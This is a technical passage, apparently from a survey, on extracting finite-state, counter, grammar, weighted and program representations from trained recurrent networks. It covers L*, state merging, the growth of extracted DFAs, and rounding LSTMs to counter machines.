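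So an LSTM need not use its counters. The architecture limits the class of automaton the network can implement, but how much of that capacity it uses depends on the task. The extracted DFAs show only that counting didn't affect the decisions on the tested strings. A cell could still count without affecting the decoder's output. According to Slimi and colleagues, researchers choose the type of automaton mainly to suit the application, using DFAs for deterministic behaviour and weighted or probabilistic automata for probabilities.

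However, a correct DFA for a language isn't always faithful to the network. On the language of strings with an even number of each letter, the LSTMs that Mali and colleagues trained correctly classified 98.5% of strings up to length 120, but only 68.5% of strings up to length 400. A correct DFA would therefore agree with the network on only 68.5% of the longer strings.

### Why training longer makes extraction easier

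All the simple RNNs that Merrill and Tsilivis trained reached 100% accuracy on their development strings within one or two epochs. The researchers kept training them and extracted a DFA after each epoch. For six of the seven languages, the number of states after merging tended to fall as training continued, with some sharp spikes. The network for differences modulo three was equally accurate after 2 epochs and after 20, but extracting a correct DFA took far fewer strings after 20.

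Mali and colleagues found the same effect by stopping training after five consecutive epochs at 100% validation accuracy. The extracted DFAs became so large that minimising them could take longer than the 1,500-second limit. The success rate fell from 6 to 4 out of 10 for LSTMs and from 5 to 3 out of 10 for simple RNNs.

One explanation is saturation. Merrill and Tsilivis report that the norm of their RNNs' weights grew during training, so extra epochs should have brought the networks closer to the saturated limit, where they are DFAs. Most other evidence of norm growth comes from transformers. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, though, because networks without a squashing function also compress their states.

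van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, study such a network. It has 100 ReLU units, and its task is to say after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. They trained it on every string of up to ten bits and extracted an automaton after each epoch. Their method gives every input string a state of its own, then treats two states as one if their vectors are almost equal (within 1% of the standard deviation of all the vectors).

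At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because the small initial weights put all the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete binary tree, with a separate state for every training string. The states began to merge at about the time the training loss reached zero. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite and the network was correct at all tested lengths, up to 10,000 bits. The final automaton still had many redundant states, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state DFA for parity.

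The merging wasn't just a matter of the whole cloud of vectors shrinking, since the average distance between vectors grew throughout training. van Rossem and Saxe explain it by continuity. If two nearby vectors call for the same outputs and only one of them produces the right ones, gradient descent can reduce the loss by moving the other vector towards it. From a simplified model of two such vectors they derive two conditions for a merger. The two strings must have the same target outputs after every continuation in the training data, and roughly

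$$N \cdot G^{\,n-m} > C$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations, $n$ the length of the shortest one, $m$ the length of the shorter of the two strings, and $C$ an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. $G$ is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances. It is below 1 for small initial weights, so the left side grows with $m$. The formula therefore predicts that long strings merge more readily than short ones, and that mergers need enough data and small enough initial weights. The experiments agree. All 103,460 pairs that merged had the same outputs after every continuation, short strings often stayed separate, and with too little data or too large initial weights the network remained a tree and guessed at chance level on longer strings. Networks with tanh, and networks trained on random regular tasks with up to seven states, behaved similarly.

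Under the first condition, the prefixes aaa and aaaa of $a^nb^n$ can't merge, because bbb completes one and not the other, but aaab and aaaabb can, because both need exactly two more b's. If all permitted mergers happen, one state remains for each combination of phase and count. These states are the configurations of the counter machine, and their number increases with the length of the training strings. More training can't compress the states of such a network below this number, so it can't reduce them to a fixed DFA.

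### Balanced brackets, one level at a time

Weiss and colleagues applied their method to two networks that had learned a language no DFA recognises. A string of round brackets and the letters a to z belongs to this language if its brackets balance. A GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, reached 100% accuracy on about 44,700 training strings, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

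It's easy to follow L* by hand at the start. With only the empty suffix in its table, L* sees two kinds of prefix, those that the network accepts and those that it rejects. Since the network rejects both ( and ), L* gives them the same state. A closing bracket then leads from this state back to the accepting one, because the network accepts. The resulting DFA wrongly accepts )), which is the first counterexample for both networks. The next steps for the GRU are:

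| Suffixes in the table | Proposed DFA | States | Counterexample | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | flawed, accepts )) | 2 | )) | 1.1 s |
| empty, ) | correct to depth 1 | 3 | (()) | 1.2 s |
| empty, ), )) | correct to depth 2 | 4 | ((())) | 2.1 s |
| empty, ), )), ))) | correct to depth 3 | 5 | (((()))) | 3.1 s |

The suffixes and state counts are derived here from the algorithm, while the counterexamples and times come from the experiment. Each later counterexample also raises the depth by one. A DFA that is correct to depth $d$ needs one state for each depth from 0 to $d$, plus a rejecting state, so it has $d + 2$ states. Both extractions reached depth 8, and the DFAs agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings.

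After that the two runs went wrong in different ways. The ninth counterexample for the GRU was a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepts, despite its perfect score in training. The next DFA resembled one for nested brackets but was not quite right. For the LSTM, finding nine counterexamples took only about 47 seconds, but L* was still processing the ninth when time ran out. A clean DFA for depth 9 has 11 states and should need only a few thousand membership queries, so L* was probably building something much larger. Weiss and colleagues say this usually happens when a network hasn't learned its language properly, and they count this LSTM among the examples.

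The extractor needed good counterexamples to find most of the counting. When Weiss and colleagues replaced their equivalence check with random strings, the extracted DFAs matched brackets only to depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. With 28 symbols, a random string of length four is (()) only once in 614,656 times on average. K-means did no better, even with up to 100 clusters, ten times the number of states in the DFA for depth 8. At best, its DFAs roughly resembled bracket matching to depth 3, and they also accepted some unbalanced strings. The latest letter may affect the state vector more than the depth does, which would lead k-means to group states by letter rather than by depth.

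L* found no fixed depth limit in either network before the network's behaviour became irregular, but this doesn't establish that either had an unbounded counter. The extraction never got beyond depth 11, the deepest nesting in the training data. A GRU with 50 units per layer can easily store a finite list of depths, and up to depth 8 the DFAs extracted from it looked just like the LSTM's.

### The size of the DFA as a clue

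The 202 states of the DFA that accepts $a^nb^n$ up to $n = 100$ show how much a DFA wastes on a counter. With a limit of $m$ instead of 100, it needs a start state, $m$ states for the number of a's so far, another $m$ for the number of b's still to come (from $m - 1$ down to 0), and a rejecting state:

$$1 + m + m + 1 = 2m + 2$$

The counter machine keeps its three control states and one counter whatever $m$ is.

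The rate at which an extracted DFA grows could help identify the kind of memory the network uses. Suppose the extractor looks for the smallest DFA that agrees with a network on all strings up to length $n$, and then increases $n$. The network's configurations can serve as the DFA's states, so the DFA never needs more states than the number of configurations the network can reach in $n$ steps. That number has a fixed limit for a saturated simple RNN or GRU and grows polynomially for a counter machine, but it can grow exponentially for a machine with a stack.

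For a lower limit, take two prefixes that some continuation separates without making either string longer than $n$. They need different states. In the four languages below, the two limits meet, and the smallest DFA has exactly this many states:

| Language | Memory | $n = 20$ | $n = 40$ | $n = 80$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of b's | two states | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Balanced brackets, one type | one counter | 12 | 22 | 42 |
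| Shuffle-2 (two types, balanced separately) | two counters | 67 | 232 | 862 |
| Nested brackets, two types | stack | 2,048 | 2,097,152 | about $2 \times 10^{12}$ |

When the length doubles, the number of states stays the same for the regular language, roughly doubles for one counter, roughly quadruples for two, and is roughly squared for the stack. A plot of automaton size against length should therefore be flat for a finite-state network, polynomial for one that counts, and possibly exponential for one that imitates a stack. This is an inference from the number of configurations, not an experimental result, although the first eight levels of the bracket extraction fit it.

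The rate at which the number of states grows with string length is better evidence against a class of machine than for one. If growth really stays exponential, neither a real-time counter machine nor a saturated LSTM can produce it. But polynomial growth doesn't prove that a network counts. For any language over a single letter, even one that no computer can decide, $n + 1$ states are enough for strings up to length $n$, one for each length. A wide finite-state network may also have so many states that the number stops growing only at lengths nobody tests.

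Drift would also distort the curve. An exact counter that adds or subtracts 1 has at most 101 possible values within 50 symbols. A counter with steps of 0.99 and −0.98 has 1,326, because the value depends separately on the number of steps up and the number of steps down. Most of these differences don't change any decision on short strings. More of them affect decisions as the strings get longer, and the curve may bend upwards as if the network had a second counter.

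Limited sampling has the opposite effect. If an extractor relied on random strings, the automata it built from the bracket networks would stop growing at four or five states, and the networks would look like finite-state machines. State merging could also hide the growth, since it compares only the two nodes' own decisions and the directions of their vectors. In an LSTM with tanh on its output, neighbouring large counts have almost the same hidden values, so their nodes may well merge even though they need different numbers of closing brackets. Comparing the cell states $c_t$ instead of $h_t$ would help. L* avoids the problem because it keeps two prefixes apart as soon as it has a suffix that distinguishes them.

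A large DFA can also come from a network that has learned a regular language badly. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU that had perfect training and test accuracy on flat lists in the JSON data format, a simple regular language. After 400 seconds of extraction, its DFA had 441 states, and the counterexamples included malformed lists that the network accepted. An LSTM trained on simple email addresses accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. For this network, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random.

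How the extracted DFAs grow matters more than how much they grow. In the bracket extraction, each new DFA up to depth 8 added one state to the end of the previous DFA's chain, connected in the same way, whereas the DFAs for lists and email addresses grew through scattered exceptions. A repeated pattern like the one for brackets is a good reason to stop enlarging the DFA and search a class of automata with counters or a stack.

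## Extracting machines with counters, weights or stacks

In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) take the whole sequence of DFAs that L* produces and infer a rule for continuing it indefinitely. They then convert the rule into a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules with the same power as a finite-state machine with a stack.

### Grammars from a growing sequence of DFAs

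Suppose the first DFA in the sequence accepts only ab, the second also accepts aabb, and the third also accepts aaabbb. Each DFA differs from the one before by a new path that reads ab, inserted between an a and the b that follows it. The algorithm compares neighbouring DFAs, marks the new states, and records which piece appeared and where. Here it finds one piece and one place to insert it, which amounts to the grammar

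$$S \to ab, \qquad S \to a\,S\,b$$

Yellin and Weiss prove that the algorithm recovers the rules if the DFAs follow them exactly. DFAs extracted from a trained network rarely follow them exactly, because L* may add two pieces at once, its first few DFAs often have the wrong structure, and the network's mistakes add stray pieces. These stray pieces seldom repeat, so the algorithm discards any piece that appears only once.

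They tested the method on LSTMs with two layers of ten units that had learned to predict the next symbol in 15 languages. To get yes-or-no answers, they counted a string as accepted if the network gave each symbol, and the end of the string, a probability above a threshold. The extracted grammar was right for ten languages, nearly right for one and wrong for four. For $a^nb^n$, the sequence had 18 DFAs, and the same piece appeared 16 times. Three of the four failures were languages with alternatives inside a piece, such as "ab or c", which L* added in separate steps.

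The successes include properly nested brackets of two and four types, although a saturated LSTM cannot recognize these languages. So the grammars probably describe more than these networks do. Yellin and Weiss intend this, since they want a grammar that extends what the network learned at limited nesting depth to unlimited depth. They judged each grammar by comparing it with the one that generated the training strings, which measures its correctness rather than its fidelity to the network.

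They chose context-free grammars because DFAs can't describe nesting and because grammars are a familiar way to present a language. The context-free class fits LSTMs poorly because it includes nested brackets of two types, which counters can't handle, and excludes $a^nb^nc^n$ and Shuffle-2, which counters can. A grammar also doesn't show whether the network uses counters or a stack when either would work. The two rules for $a^nb^n$, for example, would be the same in both cases.

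### Learning trees instead of strings

*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (Barbot, Bollig and colleagues, 2021) covers only visibly pushdown grammars. In the corresponding machines, the input symbol alone determines whether the machine pushes onto its stack, pops from it, or leaves it unchanged. The user has to specify beforehand which symbols push and which pop.

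This excludes some context-free languages. Bollig and Khmelnitsky, two of the authors, note in a comment on the website of the grammar-learning conference ICGI (2021) that palindromes are not a visibly pushdown language. The same letter would have to both push and pop.

Once the opening and closing symbols are known, every balanced string has a fixed nesting, and one can write it as a tree. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the tree for aabb, where a opens and b closes:

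$$a(a(\square, b(\square)), b(\square))$$

Each a has two branches. The left branch holds whatever the a encloses, and the right branch begins with the matching b. □ marks an empty place. A tree automaton works from the leaves upwards and gives each subtree one of finitely many states, based on its top symbol and the states of its branches. Finitely many states are enough because the tree already contains the nesting. Barbot and colleagues use a version of L* for tree automata to learn from recurrent networks trained on context-free languages. They look for counterexamples partly by sampling and partly by a guided search through the network's states, and report good preliminary results.

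In visibly pushdown machines, as in the simplified counter machines that an LSTM can imitate, the current symbol alone decides whether the memory goes up or down. For brackets of a single type, the extracted grammar describes exactly what one counter can check. But Barbot and colleagues started from the languages, as Yellin and Weiss did, and both classes include nested brackets of several types.

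da Silva and Yovine found a more serious problem. The trees in this encoding can represent only balanced strings. When the learner asks about any other tree, Barbot and colleagues' method answers "reject" without running the network. If the network accepts some unbalanced strings, the grammar can't show it.

To see how much this hides, da Silva and Yovine also ran the network on every unbalanced string the learner queried and recorded whether the network accepted it. They replaced the search through the network's states with random sampling of trees, so the method also works on transformers. On 15 languages known to be visibly pushdown, the check raised no false alarms in 24,228 such queries. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets of one type, the method extracted exactly the two-rule grammar for balanced brackets, but the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced strings queried.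 When the learner was allowed to follow up on these results, it found 9,535 accepted strings among 12,001. These shares are not error rates, because the learner chooses which strings to test. The same could happen with a recurrent network, because the original method never runs the network on unbalanced strings.

### Weighted automata

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, chose weighted automata for a different reason. Many networks return a number, such as the strength of a sentiment or the probability of a class, and a DFA can return only yes or no. Weighted automata also run quickly, and the extracted ones were about 1,300 times faster than the LSTMs they came from.

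The extraction rests on the Hankel matrix. Suppose a network's output is $\#_a - \#_b$. An extractor can arrange its outputs on eight short strings in three tables, each with the prefixes $\epsilon$ and a as rows and the suffixes $\epsilon$ and a as columns:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_b = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

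$H$ is a corner of the Hankel matrix. $H_a$ and $H_b$ contain the outputs when an a or a b comes between the prefix and the suffix. The automaton's transition matrices follow directly:

$$A_a = H_a H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_b = H_b H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The value of a string is the top right entry of the product of its matrices. For aab, that entry of $A_aA_aA_b$ is 1, which is correct. Eight outputs are therefore enough to find an automaton that counts correctly on strings of every length.

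Now suppose that the output is the count in an LSTM cell that stops at zero, as in the cell with the closing input gate. On the same eight strings only $H_b$ changes, and the method gives

$$H_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This automaton returns to its starting point at every b instead of subtracting one and stopping at zero, so it gives aab the value 0 instead of 1. Using longer strings would correct this error but reveal another, because no WFA can express an update that depends on whether the counter is zero.

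Noise in a real network's outputs makes its tables appear to require more states than they do. Spectral methods deal with this by splitting the table into components of decreasing size and dropping the small ones. In an overview of extraction methods, Weiss (2021) lists work by Rabusseau and colleagues that applies spectral methods to second-order networks. WFAs suit these networks because, without a squashing function, a second-order network updates its state by $h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$, which is exactly how a WFA computes.

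Okudono and colleagues extracted weighted finite automata (WFAs) from LSTMs with two layers of 50 units, though a WFA is not a natural fit for an LSTM. They used a weighted version of L*, in which a prefix needs no new state if its row in the table is a linear combination of existing rows. To find counterexamples, they trained a regression model to predict the WFA's internal weights from the LSTM's state, and used its predictions to choose which strings to try next.

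The first test used LSTMs trained to imitate random WFAs with 10 to 20 states. With outputs between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of the extracted WFAs against the LSTMs averaged 0.00044 in one version of the method, or a typical error of about 0.02. The extracted WFAs were larger than the originals, averaging 38 states when the originals had 20 states and 15 symbols. A plain search through all short strings did slightly better than the guided search when it had a large enough budget, but the guided search did better when the training strings excluded certain patterns. The test favours WFA extraction because each LSTM had learned from a WFA.

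The second test used balanced brackets, with digits allowed anywhere. The LSTM had to output $1 - (½)^N$ for a balanced string with brackets nested $N$ deep, and 0 for any other string. The extracted WFAs recognised brackets only to depth one with one setting and depth two with another, which Okudono and colleagues call an inevitable limitation of WFAs. The corner of the Hankel matrix for opening brackets followed by closing ones explains the limit:

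| | ) | )) | ))) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| (( | 0 | ¾ | 0 |
| ((( | 0 | 0 | ⅞ |

Each additional level adds an independent row, so a WFA needs one more state per level, just as a DFA does. But the choice of WFAs doesn't explain why the extraction stopped at depth two. The diagonal entries are all large, so dropping small components would not remove the deeper levels. More likely, the search didn't find the strings that would have revealed them. L* extracted a DFA that was correct to depth 8 from an LSTM of the same size, though on a yes-or-no version of the task.

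A WFA can count, but this didn't help here because the extractor fitted the LSTM's output, not its cells. That output is 0 for every unbalanced string, no matter how many brackets are open.

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) restricts the class further, to deterministic WFAs, which have only one path for each string and so multiply weights but never add up paths. This suits language models, where the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. But a deterministic WFA can't count. On a long run of a's, its single path has to enter a loop, and each pass through the loop multiplies the value by the same factor, so the value can halve or double with each a but can't increase by one each time.

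### Programs with integer variables

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that examines the contents of a recurrent network's state and turns the network into a short Python program. In these networks, a small feedforward network with ReLU units, rather than an LSTM cell, computes each new state from the old state and the input. MIPS searches for the smallest such network that solves the task perfectly.

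MIPS then looks for integers in the hidden states. If a single unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the differences are multiples of 1.5, so the values are

$$1.5 \times \{1, 2, 4, 5\} + 0.2$$

and the unit probably stores the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several units the same idea leads to a grid of points, usually a slanted one. Once every state has its integers, MIPS lists how they change with each input and searches for simple formulas that reproduce the list.

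The slant can make the extracted program hard to read. A network that adds up the last five numbers may store them in a mixed-up form, and the program then contains constants such as 198 and 483 that have nothing to do with the task. MIPS therefore first transforms the state so that its parts interact as little as possible, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of an integer. After this step, the program shifts five numbers along and adds them.

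Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of 10 or 20 entries, and it found a correct program for 32. It solved the running total, which is a counter that can take steps of any size. It failed on balanced brackets and on counting the even numbers so far. In some networks the states were so noisy that MIPS assigned the wrong integers to a few of them, and no formula fitted. Other networks, such as those that find the more frequent of two digits, used continuous values, so their states did not form a grid.

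Michaud and colleagues justify the class on the grounds that a network with discrete inputs is a finite-state machine and that their tasks involve bits and integers. They count a task as solved if the program is right on every test case. The networks were also right on their tests, so program and network agree at the tested lengths, but they might not agree on a list of 1,000 numbers. For binary addition, the researchers also formally proved that the program adds numbers of any length correctly, though the network might still fail on long numbers.

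### Rounding an LSTM to a counter machine

The saturated theory would suggest extracting a counter machine from an LSTM, but none of these methods does so. The researchers chose each class based on the network's output, the training language or the tasks, not the update equations. A single arXiv search for methods that extract counter machines from trained LSTMs also found none, though it could easily have missed one.

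L* would need a substantial change to return a counter machine, because it gives every count a state of its own. A query algorithm for automata with one counter has to work out which prefixes differ only in their count. That is hard to infer from yes-or-no answers alone, but an LSTM may show the count openly in one of its cells. This suggests a simple procedure:

1. Run the LSTM on short strings and record how each cell changes. A cell whose change is nearly constant for each symbol may be a counter.
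2. Round the forget and input gates to 0 or 1 and the candidates to −1 or 1. Every step is then −1, 0 or 1.
3. If a gate has different rounded values for the same symbol, find out what they depend on. It may be an earlier symbol, which belongs in the control state, or whether a count is zero.
4. Translate the decoder into a test on the control state and the rounded counts.
5. Compare the machine with the LSTM on strings much longer than those in step 1.

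As an illustration, take an invented LSTM for balanced brackets with two cells. Its output gates stay at 1 and $g$ is the identity. The first two steps of the procedure give this table:

| Cell | Symbol | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Rounded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | ( | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | +1 |
| Count | ) | 1.00 | 0.98 | −1.00 | −1 |
| Error | ( | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
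| Error | ) with brackets open | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Error | ) with none open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1 |

The last two rows contain the zero test. In the LSTM, the error cell's input gate opens when a closing bracket arrives and the count cell is below 0.5. The decoder accepts if the count cell is between −0.5 and 0.5 and the error cell is empty. The rounded machine replaces both conditions on the count with a test for zero, and it recognises balanced brackets at every length.

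The LSTM doesn't, because its steps of 0.99 and −0.98 leave the count cell at $0.01k$ after $k$ pairs of brackets. Up to 49 pairs, or 98 symbols, this has no effect on any decision and the machine's fidelity is perfect. The next table gives the LSTM's decisions on three kinds of longer string, and the share on which the machine agrees:

| Pairs | Balanced | Same string with an extra ) | Same string with an extra ( | Agreement |
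|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | accepts | rejects | rejects | 3 of 3 |
| 100 | rejects | accepts | rejects | 1 of 3 |
| 200 | rejects | rejects | rejects | 2 of 3 |

At 100 pairs the drift equals one open bracket, which the extra closing bracket seems to match. At 200 pairs the count is too far from zero for one bracket to bring it back, so the LSTM rejects everything. The agreement goes up again, although the LSTM counts no better. A test needs many balanced and nearly balanced strings to reveal the poor counting.

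Rounding can also break a working counter. Suppose an LSTM recognises $a^mb^{2m}$ by adding 0.9 at every a and subtracting 0.45 at every b. The input gate of 0.45 rounds to 0, so the rounded machine never counts down. Searching for a common unit first, as MIPS does, gives a unit of 0.45 and steps of +2 and −1. Merrill's general counter machines allow these steps because they can add any fixed amount. The same search helps when one cell mixes two counts, for example by adding 0.9 for a round bracket and 0.3 for a square one.

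Other LSTMs may have nothing to round. The procedure would return no counter for a network like the one in which Dave and colleagues saw the count collapse, and that would be the right answer even if the network scored well on its test.

### When the extracted machine is better than the network

The rounded machine for brackets is right on every string, so it disagrees with the LSTM exactly where the LSTM is wrong. Its fidelity therefore always equals the LSTM's accuracy. It is a repaired version of the network, which makes it useful as a replacement for the LSTM, but it wrongly predicts what the LSTM will do with 100 pairs of brackets.

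There is also a faithful machine for the same LSTM. It counts in units of 0.01, adding 99 at every opening bracket and subtracting 98 at every closing one, and compares the count with 50 instead of testing it for zero. This is a threshold counter machine, which is no more powerful than a general one, so in this example the faithful machine's only disadvantage is that it is harder to read. Comparing the LSTM's two machines also lets us predict where the LSTM will start to fail. In a trained LSTM the steps vary a little with the state, so a machine with fixed steps would only approximate it.

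The extraction method of Weiss and colleagues aims to match the network's behavior rather than recover the language it was trained on. They trained an LSTM on a regular language until it made no mistakes on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds and two counterexamples, L* produced the exact DFA of the target language, but the extractor rejected it because it didn't match the network.

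Yellin and Weiss's method, by contrast, discards pieces that appear only once. This removes both artifacts of L* and real mistakes by the network, but mistakes that repeat remain. In one language, the letters between brackets were optional, but the extracted DFAs always required the letter d between a pair of brackets, and the grammar kept this incorrect rule.

An extractor can provide both. Da Silva and Yovine's program outputs the grammar and a list of the unbalanced strings that the network accepted, sorted by whether they have too many opening or too many closing brackets. A similar list for the rounded LSTM would begin with the balanced strings of about 50 pairs that the LSTM rejects.
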